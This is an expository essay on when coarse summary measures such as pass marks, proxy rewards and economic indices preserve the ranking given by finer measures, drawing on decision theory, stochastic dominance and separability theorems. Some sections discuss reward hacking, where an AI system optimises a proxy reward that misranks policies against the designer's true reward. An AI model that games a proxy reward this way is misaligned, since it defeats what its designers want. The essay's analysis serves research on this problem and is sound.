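# When coarse summary measures of outcomes preserve the ranking given by finer ones

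## What it means for a coarse measure to preserve a ranking

A summary measure replaces a detailed account of outcomes with a shorter one. A pass mark reduces an exam script to a pass or a fail. A national index reduces income, schooling and health to one number, and a programmer who trains a game-playing system may reward it only for winning. People use such measures because they are easy to state, collect and compute with. They also discard differences that somebody cares about, which matters in practice if it changes which option ranks first. Sometimes the same option still ranks first, but sometimes the worst option does.

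An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described in every respect that matters to the person judging. A *plan* is anything someone can choose that leads to outcomes with certain probabilities. The *fine measure* is the detailed valuation whose ranking we want to preserve. A *coarse measure* gives the same value to some outcomes that the fine measure values differently. A *class* is the set of all outcomes that share one coarse value.

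A pupil has a week to prepare for a test marked out of ten, with a pass mark of 5. The teacher wants the pupil to learn the subject, and we assume that each mark's value to the teacher equals its number. The mark is the fine measure, and pass or fail is the coarse one. The coarse measure has two classes, marks from 0 to 4 and marks from 5 to 10. The plans are the different ways of spending the week.

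### Four standards

"Preserving the ranking" could mean several things, most of which involve *reversals*. A reversal is a pair of plans that the coarse and fine measures rank strictly in opposite orders.

The strictest standard is *equivalence*. Two measures are equivalent when they rank all the available plans identically, ties included.

A coarse measure is a *simplification* of a finer one if it loses some of the finer measure's distinctions without contradicting its ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions for the case where both measures are rewards for an AI system. If the fine measure ranks one plan above another, the coarse measure must rank the first plan at least as high as the second. If the fine measure ties two plans, the coarse measure must tie them too. At least one strict preference must also become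 a tie, because otherwise the two measures would be equivalent.

Someone who only wants to pick a plan needs only the best plan to stay best, even if the order of the others changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards that order plans the same way always have the same best plans, but two rewards with the same best plans may order the other plans differently.

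The laxest standard is a *bounded loss*: the plan chosen by the coarse measure may be the wrong one, but it falls short on the fine measure by no more than a stated amount. Skalse and Abate put this as an inequality. Take any two plans where the coarse measure scores the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second must then cost, in fine value, at most

U × (fine value of the best plan − fine value of the worst plan) × d,

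where d is a distance between the two measures and U is a fixed constant. The middle factor is there so that the loss counts as a share of everything at stake.

Three plans are enough to show the differences. Suppose the fine measure values them at 9, 6 and 2.

| Standard met | Coarse scores, in the same order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 3, 2, 1 | The ranking is unchanged |
| Simplification | 2, 1, 1 | The plans worth 6 and 2 tie |
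| Best plan stays best | 3, 1, 2 | The plans worth 6 and 2 swap places |
| Bounded loss | 2, 3, 1 | The choice falls on the plan worth 6, a loss of 3 out of a possible 7 |

Ties complicate the comparison in the table. Coarse scores of 1, 1 and 0 would also be a simplification, but they tie the plans worth 9 and 6, and a chooser with nothing else to go on might take either. In the extreme case, which Skalse and colleagues call a trivial simplification, the coarse measure gives every plan the same score. It then never contradicts the fine measure but gives no guidance. So a simplification guarantees only that the best plan is among the top scorers. The inequality for bounded loss is more demanding. Because "at least as high" includes ties, it allows for the chooser picking the worst of the tied plans.

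Whether a coarse measure meets any of the four standards also depends on which plans are available. For example, a measure can be a flawless simplification for the three ways of revising that a pupil has thought of, but no longer be one after a friend suggests a fourth.

### When outcomes are certain

If every plan leads to one known outcome, ranking plans is the same as ranking outcomes. In this setting, we can say exactly when reversals occur.

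If outcomes of equal fine value share a class, the classes can be scored without any reversal exactly when each class is an unbroken stretch of the fine ranking. An unbroken stretch includes every outcome ranked between any two of its members.

Suppose first that some class is broken, so it contains a low outcome and a high outcome with a middle outcome from another class between them. The low and high outcomes share one coarse score, and the middle outcome has a different one. Any choice of scores then reverses the ranking of one pair. If the middle outcome's score is higher, it ranks above the high outcome, and if its score is lower, it ranks below the low outcome.

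Suppose that every class is unbroken, and that an outcome c in class C ranks below an outcome d in another class D. Then all of C must rank below d, because a member of C above d would put d between two members of C, and hence inside C. By the same reasoning, every member of D must rank above every member of C, so the classes are themselves ordered. Mathematicians who study ordered sets call such a grouping a condensation, and *The Countable Condensation on Linear Orders* (Brown and Suárez, 2025) includes this inherited order in its definition. If higher classes receive higher scores, the coarse measure never reverses the finer ranking of two outcomes.

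Pass marks, letter grades and income bands all have unbroken classes, so they don't misrank options whose outcomes are certain. Goals in planning software often have broken classes. A goal divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that don't. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. States in which the monkey has bananas still differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these states are worse than many states without bananas, so the class "has bananas" is broken, and the goal alone will misrank some plans even when outcomes are certain. Wellman and Doyle conclude that a goal is still a useful approximation to a fuller set of preferences, and that a designer should check it against those preferences.

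### What uncertainty changes

Most plans have uncertain results. The usual measure of such a plan's value is its *expected value*, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the pupil has two plans. Plan A is to revise the whole syllabus lightly, which guarantees a mark of 4. Plan B is to study one topic in depth, which has a 50% chance of coming up. The mark is 5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

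On the fine measure, plan A is worth 4 and plan B is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. On the coarse measure, plan A's pass rate is 0 and plan B's is 0.5. The coarse measure therefore reverses the ranking of the plans, even though both classes are unbroken and the pass mark cannot misrank the three marks themselves.

Assigning different scores to a pass and a fail does not remove the reversal. As long as a pass scores higher, plan A still earns the fail score, and plan B earns the midpoint of the two on average, which is higher. The reversal also does not depend on even odds. If the favoured topic comes up with probability p, plan B is worth 5p marks on average, so the fine measure ranks plan A first whenever p is below 0.8. The pass rate ranks plan B first whenever p is above zero, so the two rankings conflict for every p between 0 and 0.8. The loss from following the pass rate is 1.5 marks at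 even odds and approaches 4 marks as p shrinks.

The pass mark goes wrong because it gives no weight to the step from 0 to 4 and all the weight to the step from 4 to 5. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the marks matters, but averages also depend on the size of the steps. Skalse and colleagues give a mirror image of this case, in which the true reward is a smooth bell curve along a line and the simpler reward is a step. An agent at a particular point can stay put or take a gamble that moves it to one side or the other with equal chance. The gamble has a higher average reward than staying under the bell curve, but a lower one under the step. A general proof in decision theory shows that lumping outcomes together fails in this way once every gamble over them is available.

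### Ordinal and interval scales

The example relied on the numbers 0, 4 and 5 meaning something beyond their order. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) distinguished scales whose numbers show only order from scales whose numbers show more, based on how far each scale can be relabeled without losing information.

An *ordinal scale* records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On an *interval scale*, differences are also meaningful, so the only permissible relabellings have the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive and b is any real number (Narens 1981). Centigrade and Fahrenheit are related in this way.

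Relabelling the pupil's three outcomes as 0, 1 and 5 keeps their order but reverses the ranking of the plans, because plan A is now worth 1 and plan B is worth 2.5. Doubling the original values and adding ten keeps the ranking, with plan A at 18 and plan B at 15. The order of the outcomes is therefore not enough to rank uncertain plans by their averages. Stevens made the same point about statistics. An item at the median stays there under any relabelling that keeps the order, while an item at the mean stays there only under a linear one. He did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, since they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

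The standard way to get an interval scale of value is to derive it from choices between gambles, as Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe in *Foundations of Computational Agents*. An outcome's value is the probability u at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise. If the person's preferences satisfy six axioms, including completeness, transitivity and always preferring a larger chance of the better outcome, then ranking gambles by expected u reproduces those preferences. Any positive linear rescaling of u works as well. For the teacher, a mark of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 has the value 0.8, which is also where the two plans broke even.

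Real people don't always satisfy the axioms. Poole and Mackworth report an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When people were offered a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble on saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. A fine measure elicited with one wording would differ from one elicited with the other. This is a problem for anyone who treats the fine measure as a fixed standard for the coarse measure to match, even when the coarse measure is a good one.

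### Dominance

For some pairs of plans, the step sizes do not matter even under uncertainty. Plan A *dominates* plan B if, for every threshold, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for at least one threshold A is more likely to reach it. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

To see why it helps, list the outcomes from worst to best and rewrite the expected value of a plan as

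value of the worst outcome + the sum, over all steps up the list, of (size of the step) × (probability of getting at least that far).

For plan B this gives 0 + 4 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2.5, as before. The plan determines the probabilities in this sum, and the measure the step sizes. A measure that never falls as outcomes improve has no negative steps, so if every probability for one plan is at least as large as the matching probability for another, the first plan's total is at least as large on every such measure.

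The converse also holds. The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* (2010) prove it with a pass mark, a measure that is 1 above some threshold and 0 otherwise. This measure never falls as outcomes improve, and it ranks one plan below another if the first is less likely to exceed the threshold. So whenever one plan fails to dominate another, at least one increasing measure ranks it lower.

If each class of a coarse measure covers an unbroken range of outcomes and the classes are correctly ordered, the measure never falls as outcomes improve. It therefore cannot rank a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it, though it may tie them. If dominance ranks every pair of available plans, the coarse measure cannot reverse any of those rankings, however crude its classes are. Plans with certain outcomes are a special case, since a sure 5 dominates a sure 4.

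The pupil's plans fall outside this guarantee because plan A is more likely to reach 4 and plan B is more likely to reach 5, so neither dominates. By the sum above, at even odds, plan A ranks first when the step from 0 to 4 is larger than the step from 4 to 5, and plan B ranks first when it is smaller. A weaker form of dominance does apply to the plans, but it doesn't cover pass marks. *Stochastic Dominance* also treats measures that are increasing and concave, meaning that each further gain is worth no more than an equal gain lower down. Every such measure ranks the sure 4 at least as high as the gamble. A pass mark is not concave, because it gives no credit below the threshold and full credit from there up, which makes a long shot attractive to anyone just short of the threshold.

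### The same terms in reinforcement learning

Much of the theory of coarse measures uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent interacting with an environment. In the simplest version, the agent observes the environment's *state* at each step and chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability. A *reward* function assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy*, which is a plan in the sense used above, gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Policies are ranked by *expected return*, the average return over everything that might happen under the policy. Here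 the fine measure is the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, and the coarse measure is a *proxy reward*, which the system optimises instead. Because expected return is an average, the point about step sizes applies, and a proxy reward that ranks the states correctly can still rank the policies incorrectly.

### Proofs, data and experiments

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has come across. Proofs in decision theory, welfare economics and reinforcement learning can establish that a reversal is impossible, or that one must exist between some pair of available plans. A single reversed pair is enough for the second result, even if no one would ever face a choice between those two plans. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative in this way, and they leave open whether a proxy that fails them might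 still be safe approximately, with high probability, or when a system optimises it only a little.

Researchers can use survey answers and public indices to find how often a coarse measure changes the ranking given by a finer one. When they have both the detailed data and the summary, they can count how many pairs change places and measure by how much. These counts apply to the groups or countries in the data and depend on treating one particular fine measure as correct. They are also a poor guide to what happens once people start choosing plans to raise the coarse score, because that favours plans that were rare or absent when the data were collected.

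Experiments can test whether a training method actually finds the reversals that a proof allows. Researchers train a model on the coarse reward and then score it on the fine one. The result holds only for the task, model and amount of training tested, and the experiment requires a fine measure, which designers outside the laboratory often lack.

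## Proofs from decision theory: lumping outcomes under uncertainty

Nobody can describe an outcome in every respect that matters. Someone deciding whether to buy a car can't think through every journey, repair and change in circumstances that might follow, so they compare a few rough outcomes, such as having the car and keeping the money. Decision theorists have worked out when this lumping is harmless, mostly for people who rank plans by expected value, and how it goes wrong in other cases.

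### Small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, begins with an ideal in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, after considering everything that might happen. He calls the setting of that decision the *grand world*. He admits that the ideal is absurd if taken literally, because nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead decide in *small worlds*, which leave out most detail.

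A small world is coarse because each of its states is a class of grand-world states and each of its outcomes is itself a gamble. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and no car. These are gambles, even though each looks like a sure outcome. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if an illness in the family leaves him short of money.

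The natural value for such an outcome is its average value in the grand world. Savage proved that if a person's small-world preferences satisfy his axioms for rational choice, then some set of probabilities, combined with those average values, reproduces the preferences exactly. But those probabilities may not be the person's real ones.

Suppose Jones can choose one of two lottery tickets. One wins the convertible if the summer is dry, and the other wins it if the summer is wet. A dry summer has probability 0.4. The convertible is worth 3 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0. On average, the convertible is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

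| Ticket wins if the summer is | Fine value | Average value × real probability | Average value × betting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 | ⅔ × 1.8 = 1.2 |
| Wet | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 | ⅓ × 1.8 = 0.6 |

The fine measure ranks the dry-summer ticket first. The coarse measure in the middle column ranks it second, even though its average value and probabilities are correct. To get Jones's ranking from the value 1.8, we would have to give a dry summer a probability of ⅔. Someone who saw only his bets would conclude that he expects good weather, when he just cares more about winning the car if the weather is good.

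In general, the probability that a person's bets imply for an event is its real probability multiplied by

(average advantage of the better prize, given the event) ÷ (average advantage overall).

The two probabilities agree for every event if this ratio is always 1, which gives Savage's condition for a small world to stand in for the grand one. For any two prizes f and g and any small-world event B that has some chance of happening,

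E(f − g | B) = E(f − g),

where E is the average over the grand world. Only differences between prizes enter the condition, so a dry summer may make Jones happier in general as long as it adds equally to the value of every prize. In the example, the convertible beats no car by 3 in a dry summer and by 1.8 overall, so the condition fails. It would hold if the winning number came out of a drum, because the number has no bearing on the weather or on anything else that makes a convertible worth having.

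Savage was not satisfied with his condition, because checking it seems to require the detailed knowledge of the grand world that small worlds are meant to make unnecessary. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he had no workable test of the condition.

### Partition invariance and its catch

A rule for valuing plans is *partition invariant* if it gives a plan the same value however we divide the possibilities into classes. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property, because people only ever face small-world decisions. Expected value has it when we write it as

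value of a plan = the sum, over all classes, of (probability of the class under the plan) × (average value within the class under the plan).

The proof is that regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the total. For example, a gamble that yields 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected value of 1. If we merge the two lower outcomes, the merged class has probability ⅔ and average value ½, so the gamble's expected value is still ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 2 = 1.

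The average within a class can depend on the plan, and when it does, no single number is right for all plans. Winning the convertible is worth 3 to Jones with one ticket and 1 with the other, so the average of 1.8 is wrong for both. For the pupil with the pass mark, a fail means a mark of 4 under one plan and 0 under the other.

For this reason, Joyce's version of the formula lets the value of each class depend on the plan, under both main accounts of rational choice. An act's value depends on what one should expect on learning that one will do it, according to evidential decision theory, or on what the act would bring about, according to causal decision theory. Joyce shows how to make the causal theory partition invariant as well, by calculating each class's value on the supposition that the person performs the act. By contrast, Savage's formula gives each outcome one value whatever the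 act, and Joyce points out that it is sure to be correct only when outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the person cares about.

A coarse measure, as people actually use the term, has one fixed value per class. Partition invariance alone therefore does not justify it.

### One fixed value per class

We can still say how far wrong a fixed value can go. Write m(C, a) for the average fine value within class C under plan a, and v(C) for the one value that the coarse measure gives to the class. The fine and coarse values of plan a are then

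V(a) = Σ P(C | a) × m(C, a) and K(a) = Σ P(C | a) × v(C).

If m(C, a) is the same for every available plan, we can set v(C) equal to it. K and V then agree on every plan, so the two measures are equivalent. This happens when the choice of plan affects which class occurs but not what happens within it. If late buses are ten minutes late on average on every route, and buses that aren't late are all equally good, a commuter can rank routes by the share of buses that are late and get the same ranking as with the finer measure.

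Now suppose that the averages vary, but that v(C) is never off by more than d. The gap between K(a) and V(a) is a weighted average of errors no larger than d, so it is itself no larger than d. If plan a is better than plan b by more than 2d on the fine measure, then

K(a) ≥ V(a) − d > V(b) + d ≥ K(b),

and the coarse measure ranks the two plans correctly. The same reasoning shows that whoever picks the plan with the highest coarse value gives up at most 2d of fine value. To make d as small as possible, we should set each class value halfway between the highest and lowest averages that any available plan produces for that class.

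Suppose late buses average 12 minutes late on one route and 8 on another, and the commuter counts every late bus as 10 minutes late. Here d is 2, so the guarantee covers only routes whose average delays differ by more than 4 minutes. If 30% of buses are late on the first route and 33% on the second, the true average delays are 3.6 and 2.64 minutes. The commuter's figures are 3.0 and 3.3, which favour the wrong route and would add almost a minute to the average delay. This loss is well below 4 minutes because an error in a class value affects the average only in proportion to the probability of that class. Weighting each error by its probability gives 0.6 and 0.66 minutes, so in this case the ranking would be correct for any gap above 1.26 minutes.

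The guarantee does not cover the pass mark, where no choice of scores ranks the pupil's two plans correctly as long as a pass scores higher than a fail. Any single value for a fail is off by at least 2 marks for one of the plans, so the guarantee applies only to gaps of more than 4 marks, and the plans are 1.5 marks apart.

### When every lottery is available

The pupil has only two plans, but much of decision theory assumes that people can choose any lottery over outcomes, with any probabilities. Under that assumption, a coarse measure with two or more classes always reverses the ranking of some pair of lotteries if it merges two outcomes of unequal value.

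Let x and y be the merged outcomes, with y better than x on the fine measure, and let z be an outcome in another class. Suppose first that z has the higher coarse score. Consider a lottery that gives z with a small probability ε and x otherwise. The coarse measure ranks this lottery above getting y for certain, because x and y have the same coarse score and z has a higher one. The fine measure ranks y above the lottery if ε is small enough, because the lottery's expected fine score is then close to that of x.

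If z has the lower coarse score, we can compare x for certain with a lottery that gives z with probability ε and y otherwise. The coarse measure ranks x higher, since the lottery adds only a chance of a lower score. For small ε, the fine measure ranks the lottery higher, since the lottery is worth almost as much as y. The ranking is therefore reversed whether z has the higher or the lower coarse score.

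The result depends on the fine values of x, y and z only in that y must be better than x. It holds for any way of combining coarse scores and probabilities that respects dominance, because one option in each pair dominates the other in coarse scores. So a measure that merges any outcomes cannot avoid all reversals, however its class values are chosen, unless it gives every outcome the same score.

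The proof also shows that the 2d bound cannot be tightened. If the class value is halfway between x and y, and z is given its true value, then d is half the distance from x to y. As ε shrinks, the loss from following the coarse measure approaches the full distance, which is 2d.

This reasoning depends on lotteries that a person may never be able to choose. The commuter has only a few routes, which need not resemble the lotteries in the proof. Assuming that such lotteries are available is more natural in reinforcement learning, where a policy may choose its actions at random. A theorem about reward functions, covered later, relies on this randomization.

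### Risk-weighted utility

Regrouping a sum works because expected value weights each outcome by its plain probability. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may weight outcomes differently. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* takes the step-by-step form of expected value, which weights each step up by the probability p of getting at least that far, and replaces p with r(p), where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. Buchak's main example, r(p) = p², makes a person cautious, because a half chance of doing better gets a weight of only a quarter.

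Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show what lumping does to this measure. For the gamble that yields 0, 1 or 2 with equal chances, the risk-weighted value is

0 + (⅔)² × 1 + (⅓)² × 1 = 5/9.

Merging the two lower outcomes gives a class in which they are equally likely, so its risk-weighted value is (½)² × 1 = ¼. The gamble then yields ¼ with probability ⅔ and 2 with probability ⅓, which is worth ¼ + (⅓)² × 1¾ = 4/9. Calculating the class value from the plan being evaluated was enough to preserve expected value, but here the gamble's value has still changed.

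Buchak accepts this and holds that the theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value to the person does not depend on any further facts. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) explains that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on the rest of the larger gamble. Buchak considers the need to know more before deciding a merit of the theory, since the additional facts bear on the decision.

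Some lumping still gives correct totals. In the example, a class value of ⅜ instead of ¼ would give the correct total of 5/9, and would still give the correct total if the top prize rose from 2 to 10. But if the third outcome were −1 instead of 2, the merged class would become the better part of the gamble, and its correct value would be ¼. Buchak gives the general rule in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. A single sure value can stand in for a class if the outcomes in the class are consecutive in the plan's ranking of outcomes, and that value stays correct as long as the ranking and the probabilities of the classes don't change.

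Buchak illustrates the rule with a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so a buyer can lump outcomes by whether there is a curse. Outcomes with and without a topping are interleaved in the ranking, so the buyer can't lump them by topping. An expected-value maximiser could lump either way. Unbroken classes were enough to prevent reversals between outcomes known for certain, and under risk weighting they allow some of the lumping that expected value allows.

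### The Allais gambles

Thoma and Weisberg's larger objection concerns the Allais paradox, the example that did most to motivate Buchak's theory. In the first of its two choices, most people prefer a certain $1 million (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). In the second, many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (D). No expected-value maximiser can have both preferences. If getting nothing has value 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the value of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the value of $5 million, and preferring C to D means the opposite.

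Risk-weighted utility allows both preferences. With r(p) = p² and values of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, it ranks A above B and C above D. But someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill, lose the money or have unusually good luck, so the prize is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize's single value with a bell curve of values for the lives that might follow, centred on the original value with a standard deviation of 0.2, and recalculated the values of the gambles.

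| Gamble | Prizes as final outcomes | Prizes as ranges of possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% $5 million, 90% nothing | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% $1 million, 89% nothing | 0.012 | −0.079 |

B now beats A, so the coarse description reverses the ranking given by the finer one. Adjusting the class values for risk does not correct this. If each prize gets the risk-weighted value of its own bell curve, all three values fall by 0.113. A is then worth 0.887 and B 0.877, so A still ranks first under the coarse measure.

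The damage to Buchak's theory depends on how large the background uncertainty is. Thoma and Weisberg chose a standard deviation of 0.2 because their result fails if it is much smaller. They think even 0.2 is unrealistically small, since it leaves almost no chance that life without the million turns out as well as one would normally expect life with it to be. At 0.2 they found no exponent x between 1 and 10 for which r(p) = pˣ gives both Allais preferences, but at 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 give both.

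One of Buchak's two replies is that bell curves are the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail on the low side only, and the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the high side. If the curves are strongly skewed and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² gives both Allais preferences at spreads of up to 0.17. Buchak grants that these curves are speculative too, since we don't know how people with the Allais preferences see the sums involved.

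The other reply is that people take thought experiments at face value. When asked to imagine a guaranteed million, they treat it as a guaranteed good, and the theory correctly describes their reasoning about that idealised choice. Buchak adds that experimenters have found the same preferences when the prizes were health outcomes, which are more plausibly good in themselves. Thoma and Weisberg had anticipated this sort of defence and objected that what a person should choose would then depend on how much detail the description of the choice included.

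The reply about thought experiments seems a fair defence of the theory as an account of why people find A attractive, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose with a coarse description of a real decision. Buchak agrees that calculating with the values of inner gambles gives wrong answers. Thoma and Weisberg also cite Buchak's observation that, under plausible assumptions, risk-weighted and ordinary expected value lead to much the same choices once outcomes are fully described. If so, even someone who accepts the risk-weighted theory may do better to use ordinary expected value when working with coarse outcomes.

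### Becoming aware of finer outcomes

In the cases so far, the fine measure existed even if nobody calculated it. But people also leave things out because they have never thought of them. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) ask when a choice made by someone who has missed things in this way would still look right to someone who had thought of everything. In one of their examples, a homeowner in Houston considers flood insurance and the chance of a severe hurricane but has not thought of many other events and decisions.

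They prove that two conditions are enough. The considered and unconsidered events must be statistically independent, and total value must have the form

u = s + h + k × s × h,

where s is the value from the matters the person has considered, h is the value from those the person has not, and k is a constant such that 1 + ks and 1 + kh are always positive. The proof rests on the fact that 1 + ku then equals (1 + ks) × (1 + kh). Because of independence, the average of this product is the product of the averages. The choice about insurance affects only the first factor, and the second is always positive, so whatever the owner does about the unconsidered matters, the insurance options rank the same way in the large world as in the small one. If k is zero the values simply add up, and independence is not needed.

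The formula fits a case economists often use, in which outcomes are sums of money and a person's willingness to take a given bet does not change with wealth. Independence holds less often. For example, if the hurricane would also close the firm where the owner works, and the owner is risk-averse, insurance is worth more than it appears to be in the small world.

Grant and Quiggin extend the result to a person whose awareness grows in stages. If the conditions hold at every stage, the person can review each earlier decision with a fuller view of what might have happened, ignoring any news about what did happen, and still judge it the best choice at the time. These conditions are sufficient, so a small-world choice may also be right when they fail.

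Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, covers a wider range of changes. People may discover possibilities they had missed altogether, as when a planner siting a nuclear power plant on an island has not thought of a tsunami. They may also split a possibility they had treated as one, such as a tsunami from any direction, and both kinds of change can affect outcomes as well as states. Dietrich shows that six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when awareness is fixed, are equivalent to maximising expected value at every stage while following three rules of revision:

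- The values of outcomes that the change leaves intact may be rescaled, but only in the way Centigrade converts to Fahrenheit.
- The probabilities of events that the change leaves intact all rise or fall in the same proportion.
- Enough probabilities never change at all.

Some rescaling of values is unavoidable, because in general no choice of scales keeps every value fixed through every change. Rescaling preserves the ranking of plans that the change does not affect. If two plans differ only on intact events, and lead only to intact outcomes on those events, the change multiplies the difference between their expected values by a positive number, so they stay in the same order.

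Outcomes that split have no such protection, because none of the three rules ties the value of a class to the values of the outcomes it splits into. A cook who assigned a single value to "a hot dinner" and then starts to distinguish salty dinners from bland ones can follow all three rules, yet the recipe that ranked first may now rank last.

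## Proofs from welfare economics: when one index can replace several goods

Economists merge goods in much the same way as decision theorists merge outcomes. Someone studying nutrition may want to work with only two goods, food and money left over for everything else. They then need a single number, an *index*, for the amount of food in a basket of bread, eggs and apples. The index is a coarse measure because many different baskets get the same number. Whether it preserves a shopper's ranking of baskets depends on how the goods in the basket interact with goods outside it.

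### Coffee, tea and sugar

Suppose a café customer values a bundle of drinks and sugar at

value = coffee × sugar + tea.

Suppose a customer values coffee more with sugar but drinks tea without it. We want to replace the amounts of coffee and tea with a single amount of "hot drinks".

| Bundle | Value with 2 sugars | Value with no sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees, 1 tea | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
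| 1 coffee, 2 teas | 1 × 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 × 0 + 2 = 2 |

The customer prefers the first bundle when both come with sugar and the second when neither does. No index of hot drinks can match these preferences, because it gives each bundle the same number with or without sugar. It therefore either ranks the bundles wrongly in one of the two cases or ties them and misses the customer's preference in both.

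The customer's preferences are not *separable*. A group of goods is separable if the ranking of bundles within the group does not depend on the amounts of goods outside it. Decision analysts call this *preferential independence*. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol a week, but prefers the bicycle when she has none.

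Coffee and sugar form a separable group, which hot drinks did not. The customer ranks combinations of coffee and sugar by coffee × sugar however much tea there is, so an index of "sweetened coffee" can replace the two goods without changing the customer's ranking.

### The separability theorem

A single index can replace a group of goods without loss exactly when the group is separable. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, trace the idea to Leontief and Sono, who arrived at it independently, and to later work by Strotz and Gorman on how households budget. Write x for the goods in the group, z for everything else and u(x, z) for the value of the whole bundle. An index f replaces x without loss if

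u(x, z) = U(f(x), z),

where U rises with f.

Bergstrom first supposes that such an index f exists and that x beats x′ alongside some particular z. Then f(x) is higher than f(x′), so x beats x′ alongside every other z too, and the group is separable. Conversely, suppose the group is separable. Take any z as a reference point and let f(x) be the value of x alongside it. Two bundles with the same f tie at the reference point, so by separability swapping one for the other never changes the total value, whatever z is.

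For hot drinks, with 2 sugars as the reference point, f is 2 × coffee + tea. Two coffees with one tea and one coffee with three teas both score 5. Without sugar, the two bundles are worth 1 and 3, so the index loses information the customer cares about.

If value changes smoothly with the amounts, a group is separable from an outside good exactly when the rate at which a person would swap one good in the group for another does not depend on the amount of the outside good. Our customer would swap one coffee for two teas when there are 2 sugars, but for three teas when there are 3, so coffee and tea are not separable from sugar.

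Separability lets a household budget in stages. It can give someone a sum for clothes, and that person can spend it well without knowing what else the household buys. Blackorby and colleagues distinguish the conditions for spending this sum well from the conditions for deciding its size using a single clothing price. The same mathematics applies to firms. Primont (2022), in *Functional Structure and Aggregation*, describes production processes with dozens or hundreds of inputs, which separability reduces to a few aggregates.

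When separability fails, the error may still be small. Suppose the café always provides between 1 and 3 sugars, and we score hot drinks as 2 × coffee + tea. The value this score gives each coffee is off by at most 1. The score correctly ranks two bundles that differ by one coffee whenever their true values differ by more than 1, and two bundles that differ by four coffees whenever their true values differ by more than 4.

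Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, observes that every empirical study of consumption assumes separability, explicitly or implicitly, but that almost nobody tests it. He also proves that testing it is computationally hard, even with a fixed number of goods. Moreover, passing a test may be weak evidence of separability. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) uses a measure that falls as an assumption rules out more of the choices a researcher might observe. For 24 goods in six groups of four, the measure is at most 0.07 for separability, so the assumption is demanding. With three groups of eight, the measure can reach 0.73, so purchase records may do little to reveal a bad index that covers many goods.

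### Additive indices

Many indices go further and add up a separate score for each good:

value = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

An additive formula requires much more than one separable group. If at least three goods matter, such a formula exists exactly when every subset of the goods is separable, a result Bergstrom credits to Debreu. Coffee and tea are not separable from sugar, so adding separate scores for coffee, tea and sugar cannot reproduce the customer's ranking. An index that multiplies its components, as the Human Development Index does, needs the same condition, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

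With only two goods, separability is not enough to make value a sum of two scores, one for each good. Bergstrom's counterexample is the value x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂². The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) are both worth 3, and the bundles (3, 2) and (8, 1) are both worth 17. If value were a sum of two scores, we could add these two equations and cancel the scores that appear on both sides. Then (1, 2) and (8, 0) would be tied, but they are worth 7 and 8.

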